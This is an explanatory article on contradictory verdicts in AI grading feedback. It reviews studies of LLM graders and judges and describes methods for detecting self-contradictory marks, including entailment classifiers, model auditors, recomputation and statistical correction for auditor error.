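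To compare the scores with the feedback, the researchers had a program find sentences that mentioned a rubric trait, such as organisation or grammar, and a second model classify each mention as praise or criticism. On the undergraduates' essays, criticism became rarer as the score rose and often almost disappeared at the highest scores. On one set of school essays, the pattern was clear for content and organisation but irregular for word choice, sentence fluency and conventions.

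#### Why a strong correlation can hide contradictions

A trend across thousands of essays reveals little about any one of them. Suppose an AI grader marks 1,000 essays. Its feedback supports a pass for 500 and a fail for the other 500, but its verdict goes against the feedback 25 times in each direction. The correlation between feedback and verdict is

(475 × 475 − 25 × 25) / (500 × 500) = 0.9.

Most schools would consider 0.9 excellent, yet 50 students would have feedback that contradicts their result.

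Correlation also ignores errors that affect every essay equally. If a grader always gives one mark fewer than its own evidence and rule require, its scores correlate perfectly with the required scores even though every one is contradictory. The comparison with human graders shows a milder version of this problem. On one set of school essays, Llama 3's scores correlated at 0.57 with the first human grader's, but the weighted kappa was only 0.30, probably because the model tended to score lower.

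This kind of analysis could miss the failed three-source essay, because Mathew and colleagues discarded neutral mentions, and "Three sources, two required" neither praises nor criticises the essay.

### Feedback on a statistics exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on students' answers to a mock exam. Seventy students at the University of Munich took the exam, which had 38 questions. GPT-4 had the question, the instructor's solution and the scoring guidelines for each answer. One researcher read all the feedback and a second checked only the items the first had flagged, so the error count leaves out any errors the first researcher missed.

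They found errors in 167 items, or 7.0%. Their definition was broad and included wrong German words and anything else that might confuse a first-year student. Errors were more common in feedback on wrong answers (11%) than in feedback on right ones (2.6%). Six mistakes account for 102 of the 167 items:

| Mistake in the feedback | Items | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Used an earlier table of data instead of the new one | 34 | Wrong evidence |
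| Treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children | 30 | Wrong evidence |
| Showed one formula for the chi-squared statistic but explained another | 14 | Mismatched explanation |
| Rejected a correct answer over euros and cents | 10 | Close to a contradictory verdict |
| Confused ordinal data, which have an order, with nominal data, which don't | 8 | False statement about statistics |
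| Implied that Spearman's correlation works only for continuous variables | 6 | False statement about statistics |

The remaining errors were more varied. In a few cases GPT-4 invented material, such as birds and fish in a question about dogs and cats.

#### A correct answer marked wrong

The ten rejected answers most resemble the failed essay. Students had to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021, which meant that households spent about 0.30 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. In the published example, GPT-4 credited the student with understanding the concept and stated the correct interpretation as "0.3021 Euro (about 30 cents)", but then objected to the student's "30 cent".

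That feedback treats two amounts as equal but rejects one of them. The verdict is contradictory if an equivalent answer should earn the mark, which is a reasonable assumption because neither the question nor the instructor's solution specified which unit to use. A strict rule about units or rounding would make the rejection consistent. (The paper's main text describes the reverse, with students answering in euros and GPT-4 requiring cents.) Herklotz and colleagues expect most students to spot the mistake, but point out that it could mislead those already unsure of their answer.

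#### A calculation that doesn't add up

The published example of the mistake about children contains a further error. GPT-4 predicted a household's holiday spending like this:

259.02195 + 0.27891 × 2,700 − 66.71902 × 2 = 945.3599.

The left side comes to 878.64. The formula gives the printed result if the 2 is replaced with a 1, which was the exam's code for a household with any number of children. The feedback's result is therefore correct for that code, but its working is wrong. GPT-4 had the instructor's solution in its prompt, so it may have copied the result from there, much as models copied altered products in Cui and colleagues' experiment. This mismatch is a reasoning-answer inconsistency, but not a contradictory verdict on the student. A student who repeats the calculation as written will get a different number and may not know which part to trust.

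#### No rate for classroom use

The study gives an overall error rate but no rate of contradictory verdicts, and none of the other studies described here gives one for classroom use. The ten rejected answers make up 0.4% of the feedback, but they all concern one question on one exam, and the model is now old. In a survey after the course, 93% of respondents found the feedback rather or very useful, but this does not measure how often verdicts were contradictory.

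### Credit for steps that depend on an error

In long proofs, an early mistake can make later steps worthless. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested whether AI graders account for this. They wrote 48 flawed solutions to six problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad by planting errors in correct proofs, and experts graded each one from 0 to 7. The proofs are not students' work, but the task resembles ordinary marking. In the main setting, the model received the proof, a correct solution, and a marking scheme with points for each part. The experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76, while every model's agreement with the experts was below 0.70.

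The solution to one problem, about sharing out cupcakes, needed a graph connecting people to groups of cupcakes. A flawed proof connected people to single cupcakes, then applied Hall's theorem, a result about matching, to the wrong graph. The human grade was 0, while Gemini 3 Pro's grades averaged 5.25 over 16 attempts. Gemini deducted marks for the graph's definition but gave full credit for both later parts, on the grounds that they were correct "despite the initial setup error".

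GPT-5 mini made a similar error on the same problem. It noted that the step using Hall's theorem relied on the mistaken definition, but still awarded partial credit.

Whether these verdicts are contradictory depends on the marking scheme. If the scheme gives no points for a step that rests on a false definition, GPT-5 mini's partial credit contradicts its own finding. But the 2025 scheme seems to have assigned points part by part, because Ospanov and colleagues mention overarching deductions only for the 2026 version. Under such a scheme, Gemini's total follows from the points it awarded. The experts were applying a rule about dependent steps that may not have been in the scheme the model received. If so, the remedy is to add it.

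#### When a marking scheme makes grading worse

Models generally graded better with the grading scheme and the correct solution than without them, but some smaller models did worse. In the paper's most extreme case, Kimi K2.5 gave a worthless proof an average grade of 0.69 without this material and 7.00 with it. Kimi first objected that the proof misunderstood how to construct the graph, but when given the material, it called the same graph "a viable reformulation". These judgments conflict with each other, but neither grade is a contradictory verdict because each matches the judgment in its own response.

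Ospanov and colleagues suggest that weaker models match a proof to the wording of the grading scheme, so a proof that mentions Hall's theorem gets the points for Hall's theorem. They expect larger models to carry an early error forward into later parts, although Gemini 3 Pro did not do so with the cupcake proof. They chose their comparisons for the size of the gap, so these cases don't show how often the problem occurs.

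### One step, two verdicts

A grader can also apply a rule strictly to one student and loosely to another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports this pattern in a test where 24 models checked 300 logic proofs, half of them correct. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and other models wrote the rest. Each model had to return a true-or-false verdict and, if it rejected the proof, describe the first error. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 92% of the proofs, and on 86% it also correctly identified the error if there was one.

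One of the permitted rules, De Morgan's law, turns "not (*P* and *Q*)" into "not *P* or not *Q*". Applied to "not (not *A* and *C*)", it gives "not not *A* or not *C*". Shortening "not not *A*" to "*A*" required a separate step in this proof language. GPT-5 marked one proof as wrong for skipping that step:

not (not *A* and *C*) → *A* or not *C*.

In another proof, it accepted a line that skipped the same step:

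not (not *B* and *A*) → *B* or not *A*.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare inconsistency between a model's responses to a teacher who penalises a step in one assignment and gives full credit for it in the next. Such grading would be unfair to students, but it isn't a contradictory verdict, because neither response contradicts itself.

GPT-4.1 did give a contradictory verdict in the same experiment. It rejected a correct proof because of one line. In the error field, it described the supposed error, then withdrew the objection and concluded that the proof was correct and the field should be empty. The instructions named the verdict field before the error field, so GPT-4.1 may well have rejected the proof before working through it. Grok-4 did something similar on another proof, with a page-long error report that ended "I think the proof is correct."

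Some models write longer error descriptions when they reject a correct proof. DeepSeek-V3's averaged 281 characters when it was right and 424 when it had rejected a correct proof. Several other models also showed a reliable difference, but the strongest made too few such mistakes to tell. A long explanation is a reason to recheck a mark, though a short one doesn't show that the mark is right.

### What quoted evidence can show

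Teachers may trust feedback more when it quotes the student's work. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) examined how quotations relate to marks, using human rather than AI graders. Ten expert tutors produced 400 gradings of 100 stories by secondary school students. They marked each story out of 40 across ten criteria, such as plot, characters and accuracy, and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria.

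Talsania and colleagues devised a formula to reconstruct a score from this record, then removed parts of the record. Removing the information about the criteria changed the reconstructed scores substantially, while removing quoted passages changed them very little. They conclude that tutors may use quotations mainly to justify a judgment they have already made.

The formula itself may explain much of this difference. For each criterion, it calculates

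*p* = (1/|*S*|) Σ (mark / maximum mark),

where *S* is the set of quoted passages and the sum has one term for each passage. Every term is the same, so the average is just the mark divided by the maximum. One tutor gave a story a third of the marks for characters and quoted four passages:

*p* = (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33) / 4 = 0.33.

Removing three of the four passages leaves *p* at 0.33, and only removing all four would reduce it to zero. But removing the criterion takes the mark itself out of the calculation.

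The tutors also never marked the stories again, so the test can't show whether a passage influenced their marks. A better test would change the passage and check whether the tutors gave the story a different mark.

More quotations in a tutor's feedback did not mean a higher mark. One tutor quoted four passages when giving a story a third of the marks for characters, but only one when giving another story full marks for theme. A quotation shows that the student wrote the passage, but the rubric determines what it is worth. The same caution applies to AI feedback, though a study of people can't show how a model uses evidence.

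### Separating the argument from the mark

Grading can be split into two steps to make the mark depend on evidence. A model first records what the essay contains, and a separate request then produces the mark from only that record and the rubric. If the record leaves out the essay's length and style, neither can influence the mark directly. The second step can still fail, because a model given a record that the essay cites three sources and a rubric that requires two may return "fail".

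Ospanov and colleagues divided the work differently in a system called MABGrader. For each possible grade from 0 to 7, the model writes a case for that grade. The same model then rates how fair each case is, from 1 to 5. An upper confidence bound algorithm, the same kind that Gemma2 27B had to follow in the bandit game, selects which cases to rate again.

On the 48 olympiad proofs, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the human grades from a weighted kappa of 0.45 to 0.63. Its grades had been about 1.4 points too high on average, which fell to 0.3. MABGrader chose 0 for the cupcake proof. Taking a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts barely helped, because the attempts mostly repeated the same mistakes.

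Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the cases, not from the algorithm that chooses among them. With Qwen3.5-27B, agreement was 0.30 for ordinary grading, 0.56 when the judge rated every case five times, and 0.57 with the algorithm. The benefit varied by model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreement rose only from 0.64 for a majority vote with the same grading prompt to 0.66.

MABGrader gives the model a grade to defend before it writes its argument, whereas some systems gather evidence first. For every proof, it produces arguments for eight different grades, at most one of which can be right. The judge that rates these arguments may be unable to tell good ones from bad ones. For one proof with an indexing error, the model called the error a slip when arguing for a 7 and a serious gap when arguing for a 5. The judge gave both arguments the highest rating, and the program broke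 the tie by choosing the lower grade, which matched the human one.

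## How to detect contradictory verdicts in graded feedback

A teacher can find a contradictory verdict by working out which verdict the feedback's own evidence and rule require, then comparing it with the one the student received. This is easy by hand for a few essays. A school with thousands needs a program to make the comparison, and has to allow for the program's mistakes.

### Checking one piece of feedback

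1. Write down the evidence, the rule and the verdict separately, then cover the verdict.
2. Compare the evidence with the student's work.
3. Compare the rule with the rubric. If the feedback doesn't state a rule, use the one in the rubric.
4. Work out which verdict the stated evidence and rule require. If they allow more than one, write "undetermined".
5. Uncover the verdict and compare it with the result of step 4.

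A teacher who covers the verdict is less likely to read the evidence in a way that fits the grade. If step 2 or 3 reveals a mistake, the teacher needs to do step 4 twice, once with the original statements to check whether the verdict contradicts them, and once with the corrected statements to find what the verdict should have been.

Here is the procedure on three invented items from the marking of a science report:

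| Rubric | Student's report | Feedback | Verdict the feedback's statements require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names at least one source of error | Names two | "You name two sources of error and need at least one. Not met." | Met | Contradictory verdict |
| Does not leave any measurement without a unit | Gives units for all five measurements | "All five measurements have units. Not met." | Met | Contradictory verdict |
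| Lists at least four pieces of equipment | Lists five | "You list three pieces and need four. Not met." | Not met | Wrong verdict, but not contradictory |

In the third item, only step 2 finds the problem. The feedback is coherent, so any method that looks for contradictions will pass it.

The second item has a negated criterion, which is easier to check by counting the measurements without a unit. The criterion is met when that count is zero. According to the feedback, all five measurements have units, so the count is zero and the verdict should be "met".

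A rubric might instead list the fault itself, as in "leaves a measurement without a unit: −2 points". The same evidence now requires the answer "false", because the fault is absent. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal tasks with rubrics, and the HealthBench prompt both give the judge an example of this. A checker who reads "false" as "failed" will report a contradiction where there is none, so it helps to note beside each criterion what "true" means.

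### Partial credit and numeric scores

The procedure is simplest when the rule allows only one verdict, as some numeric rules do. For example, if a history question gives one mark for each cause the student explains, up to four, feedback that credits three causes and awards two marks is contradictory.

Other marking schemes describe levels, such as "3–4 marks: clear explanation with some detail". Feedback that calls an explanation clear and fairly detailed could support a 3 or a 4, so in step 4 the checker should record the lowest and highest scores that the evidence allows and flag the feedback only if the actual score falls outside that range.

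The checker finds fewer contradictions when the range is wider. Zhang and colleagues' auditor allowed small differences in ratings and had instructions not to flag a rating just because it would have graded the answer differently. Allowing small differences can hide an important error near a pass mark. For example, if the pass mark is 5 and the evidence supports a 5, a student who gets a 4 fails because of a one-mark difference. It is safer to compare the pass-or-fail result as well as the score.

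More specific feedback narrows the range of scores consistent with it. Zhang and colleagues prompt the judge to identify the important missing requirements whenever it gives less than 10. A school could also ask how many marks were lost for each one. If the feedback deducts one mark for spelling and two for a missing conclusion, the score must be 7 out of 10.

### Automating the comparison

There are four main ways to automate steps 4 and 5:

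| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | Verdicts that don't follow from the rationale | Contradictions in wording or subjects unlike its training data |
| Model auditor | The same, with an explanation a person can check | Contradictions that it misreads in the same way as the grader |
| Recomputing by program | Totals that don't follow from the criterion verdicts | A wrong verdict on a single criterion |
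| Paired criteria | Verdicts that change when only the wording changes | Errors that the grader makes on both wordings |

None of them checks the evidence against the student's work, so all four need a separate check for step 2.

#### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier decides whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For the first item in the science report, the premise would be "The report must name at least one source of error. It names two", and the hypothesis would be "The criterion is met".

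*ROSCOE* (2022) was an early collection of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. Some scores measured how similar the steps were in meaning, and others used an entailment model to look for pairs of steps that contradicted each other. Their agreement with human judgments varied widely. One similarity score had a correlation of 0.66 for one type of error and −0.55 for another. The search for contradictory pairs also misses the contradictions in the science report, as does any method that compares statements two at a time.

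Cao and colleagues avoid this problem, because their classifier reads the question and all the reasoning together. Its reliability depended on the subject:

| Subject | Inconsistent responses it caught | Consistent responses it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 98% | 3% |
| Spatial questions | 87% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 14% |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-5's labels, so a school would need to test the classifier again on its own feedback.

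A language model trained to detect contradictions may be more accurate than a search of the feedback for keywords and words such as "not". *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) compared the two approaches on a similar problem, deciding whether a radiologist's report agreed with a list of scores from an image classifier. A small language model trained for the task was right 98.5% of the time, while a program that used keywords and negation rules was right 80.5% of the time. Most of the difference came from cases that depended on how the report described a finding. Without the training, the language model scored close to 50%, no better than guessing.

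The comparison probably favours the trained model somewhat, because the same automatic labeller produced both its training labels and the test answers. Its lead was similar on a second, less carefully filtered test, where it scored 93.4% and the rules scored 75.3%.

The design of the test is useful for anyone who wants to try out a checker. Cheng and colleagues paired each of two reports with each of two sets of scores, which gave two consistent pairs and two inconsistent ones. For grading, the four cases could be:

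| Rationale | Verdict | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "You name two sources of error and need one." | Met | Consistent |
| "You name two sources of error and need one." | Not met | Contradictory |
| "You name no sources of error and need one." | Met | Contradictory |
| "You name no sources of error and need one." | Not met | Consistent |

A checker that looks only at the verdict, for example by flagging every "not met", gets exactly half of these right, and so does one that reads only the rationale. Cheng and colleagues adopted this design after an earlier version, with errors inserted into the reports, proved too easy, since a model that saw only the report scored well on it.

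#### A model as auditor

A general language model can also act as the auditor. The simplest prompt asks whether the feedback contradicts itself, but it is better to have the auditor identify the two conclusions first. Jia and colleagues divide the task into four steps:

1. Extract the conclusion that the reasoning supports.
2. Extract the final answer, and replace an option letter with the option's text where possible.
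3. Compare the two, ignoring differences such as a missing unit or a number in another format.
4. Answer "N/A" if there is no valid final answer.

If a person disagrees with the auditor, the intermediate answers show where it went wrong. Cao and colleagues used a similar method to label test responses, and left the correct answer out of the prompt so that it couldn't influence what the auditor extracted. For grading, a developer can also leave out the grader's verdict so that it doesn't influence the auditor. The auditor works out its own verdict from the evidence and the rule, and a program compares the two verdicts.

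Breaking up the task probably helps, since GPT-4 was about twice as good at finding faulty responses when it checked for each kind of bad reasoning separately. Even so, contradictions are hard for models to detect. Wang and colleagues studied questions about images and compared five judge models with human labels on 2,500 responses. One judge that read only the text was right 99% of the time when it flagged a response for exposing draft reasoning, but only 49% of the time when it flagged a contradiction. It also missed 30% of the contradictions that people had found. The task was harder than usual, since about 30% of the sample consisted of responses on which three models had disagreed.

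An auditor may also repeat the grader's mistake. If the grader reads "does not leave any measurement without a unit" as a ban on units, an auditor that misreads it the same way will approve the verdict. Using a model from another company as the auditor may not make much difference. Han and Kim expected judges from the same company to agree more than judges from different companies, but found almost no difference. Rewriting the criterion as a count before the auditor sees it addresses the cause more directly.

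#### Recomputing the verdict by program

When a rubric has several criteria, a program can calculate the total from the verdicts, as in HealthBench. Suppose the rubric for the science report has two desirable criteria, worth 5 and 3 points, and a fault, "leaves a measurement without a unit", worth −2. A report that meets both desirable criteria and gives a unit for every measurement should score (5 + 3) / 8 = 100%.

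If the judge writes that all the units are there but marks the fault "true", the program calculates (5 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 75%. The arithmetic is correct, but one of the three verdicts is wrong.

For criteria that depend on a count, the model can return only the evidence, such as "sources of error: 2", and a program can apply the rule. The verdict can't contradict the recorded evidence unless someone entered the rule incorrectly. The model can still miscount, so it should also list the items it counted. This doesn't work for criteria such as "explains the result clearly", because a program can't apply a rule that depends on judgment.

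#### Paired criteria

The remaining method is to look for structure flips, where the verdict changes when the same criterion is reworded, for example from "gives a unit for every measurement" to "does not leave any measurement without a unit". A flip doesn't show which verdict is wrong or whether the rationale was correct, so a person still has to go through the five steps for both verdicts.

The two wordings can be in different languages. When Han and Kim gave six models the same requirement in Korean and English, the verdict changed in 10.8% of cases for affirmative wordings and in 15.0% to 15.7% for the other structures. Some of these changes would have happened without any rewording, since three identical requests also produced some disagreement, most of all from GPT-5.4 nano. Repeating each wording a few times helps separate the effect of the wording from random variation.

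Reversing the criterion tests for a different weakness. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) replaced a criterion in each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations with its opposite and had a judge assess the same answer again. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

Some of the unchanged verdicts in those figures may be correct. An answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meanings were reversed, but two criteria can have opposite meanings and both be false. A school that uses this test should choose pairs in which exactly one criterion must be true, such as "names a source of error" and "names no source of error".

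### How counting rules change the rate

Once a school has a checker, it still has to decide what counts as inconsistent. Suppose it audits 100 pieces of feedback. In 75, the rationale supports the verdict, and in 5 it contradicts the verdict. Another 12 are too vague to support any verdict, and the remaining 8 contain no valid verdict. The rate could be 5%, 18% or 25%:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
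|---|---|---|
| Count only contradictions | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Count contradictions and vague rationales, and leave out feedback with no valid verdict | (5 + 12) / 92 | 18% |
| Count everything that the checker can't confirm as consistent | (5 + 12 + 8) / 100 | 25% |

The middle rule is close to the rules used by Jia and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Jia and colleagues leave out responses with no valid answer, but count reasoning that fails to justify the answer. Zhang and colleagues' auditor also flags vague explanations, and their rate covers only the judgments it audited successfully.

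Cao and colleagues' labelling instructions give the strictest rule, which counts a response as inconsistent if the judge can't extract a conclusion from the reasoning or from the answer. But their formula divides by the number of "valid" samples, those from which the judge could extract both conclusions. If the unextractable responses were left out entirely, the rate in this example would be 5 / 80, or about 6%.

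#### Explaining a rate of 100%

The strangest result in Cao and colleagues' paper is that a 2-billion-parameter model was inconsistent in 100% of its responses to visual puzzles. The choice of rule probably explains most of this. If the model had written a definite conclusion each time, some of its answers should have matched that conclusion by luck. With four options, an answer chosen without regard to the reasoning would match about a quarter of the time. The chance of no matches in just 100 such responses is 0.75¹⁰⁰, less than one in a trillion.

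The model's reasoning probably seldom named an option. To reach 100% through contradictions alone, the model would have had to avoid its own conclusions systematically, which is much less likely. Cao and colleagues warn in their instructions for labelling the puzzle responses that the reasoning is often short and may not reach a conclusion. The reasoning may also have named colours or shapes that were not among the options, which the test labelling treats as no conclusion.

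The paper doesn't report how many of the responses lacked a conclusion, so the explanation remains an inference. Without that count, we can learn almost nothing from the 100% figure about how often this model contradicts itself, and the true rate could be close to zero. Reporting contradictions, missing conclusions and missing answers separately would avoid the problem.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

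An auditor misses some contradictory verdicts and flags some consistent feedback. Two measures capture these errors: sensitivity, the share of contradictory verdicts that the auditor flags, and specificity, the share of consistent feedback that it does not flag.

Suppose an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 80 of 1,000 pieces of feedback. If *θ* is the true rate of contradictory verdicts, the flagged share *p* is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

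*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for *θ*, which gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With these numbers, *θ* = (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.65, or about 4.6%. The 1,000 pieces of feedback then divide roughly like this:

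| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 32 | 14 | 46 |
| Not contradictory | 48 | 906 | 954 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The auditor is right about 95% of the consistent feedback, but 48 of its 80 flags (60%) are false alarms. Consistent feedback is so much more common than contradictory feedback that wrongly flagging 5% of it produces more false alarms than correct flags. A flag is therefore a reason to reread the feedback before changing the grade.

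#### Estimating sensitivity and specificity

A school can estimate both quantities by having people label some of both the flagged and the unflagged feedback, since any contradictory verdicts the auditor missed are in the unflagged feedback.

One practical plan is to have people label all 80 flagged items and a random 200 of the 920 unflagged ones. Suppose they find 32 contradictory verdicts in the first group and 3 in the second. The unflagged items then contain about 3/200 × 920 = 14 contradictory verdicts, so sensitivity is 32 / (32 + 14), or about 0.70.

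The sample contains every flagged item but fewer than a quarter of the unflagged ones, so pooling the 280 labels greatly overstates the auditor's sensitivity, at 32 / 35 = 0.91.

The labels can also be used to estimate the true rate for this batch without the correction formula, as (32 + 14) / 1,000 = 4.6%, but this estimate is uncertain. Finding three cases in 200 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3% for the rate among unflagged items. The auditor could therefore have missed between 3 and 40 contradictory verdicts, which puts the overall rate between 3.5% and 7.2% and the sensitivity between 45% and 92%.

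The people who label the feedback shouldn't see the auditor's decision before they label it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have made the labellers more likely to agree with it. The study had too few labels to rule this out.

#### Using the rates on new feedback

The formula is more useful when a school wants to audit a new batch without labelling it. The uncertainty then comes from the new batch and from both estimated rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine them like this:

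Var(*θ*) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

In this formula, *n* is the size of the new batch, *q*₁ is the sensitivity, and *q*₀ is the specificity. *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of contradictory and other items that people have labelled. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.70 comes from 50 contradictory items and the specificity of 0.95 from 200 others. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is then about 2.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 4.6%, so it runs from zero to almost 10%.

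Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Labelling 1,000 non-contradictory items instead of 200 narrows the interval to between 1.2% and 8.0%. Labelling 250 contradictory items instead of 50 hardly changes it. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample of each kind, perhaps ten items, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling.

#### When the correction fails

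The correction can produce impossible results. If the same auditor flagged only 4% of a batch, the formula would give (0.04 − 0.05) / 0.65, or about −1.5%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measured how often models recommended films and products that weren't in a catalogue, and it got negative rates like this. For the film catalogue, one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

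A weak auditor causes a similar problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. For an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by 20 percentage points.

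The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same from one batch to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a developer can reuse them for another model only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on that model's responses. The rates can also differ between subjects. Cao and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged 3% of consistent responses to puzzles and 14% in mathematics. A school that measured the rate on puzzles and then audited mathematics feedback would mistake most of the extra false alarms for contradictory verdicts.

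Items from the same student or the same exam question also tend to share errors, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of scientific papers, handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers, rather than individual comparisons, 10,000 times. It also redrew the sensitivity and specificity each time, so the final interval also reflected the uncertainty in those two rates. A school could do the same, resampling whole students or questions.

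Finally, the sensitivity and the flagged share must refer to the same unit. If the auditor flags individual criteria, its sensitivity per essay is the wrong number to use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) had this problem with a judge that monitored customer transactions. The study measured sensitivity, about 0.2, by type of fault but counted the flagged share in conversation turns, so it treats its corrected rates only as rough illustrations. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and no false alarms, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%. In one data set the judge flagged nothing, but this is very weak evidence that there were no faults, because the judge's sensitivity was so low.
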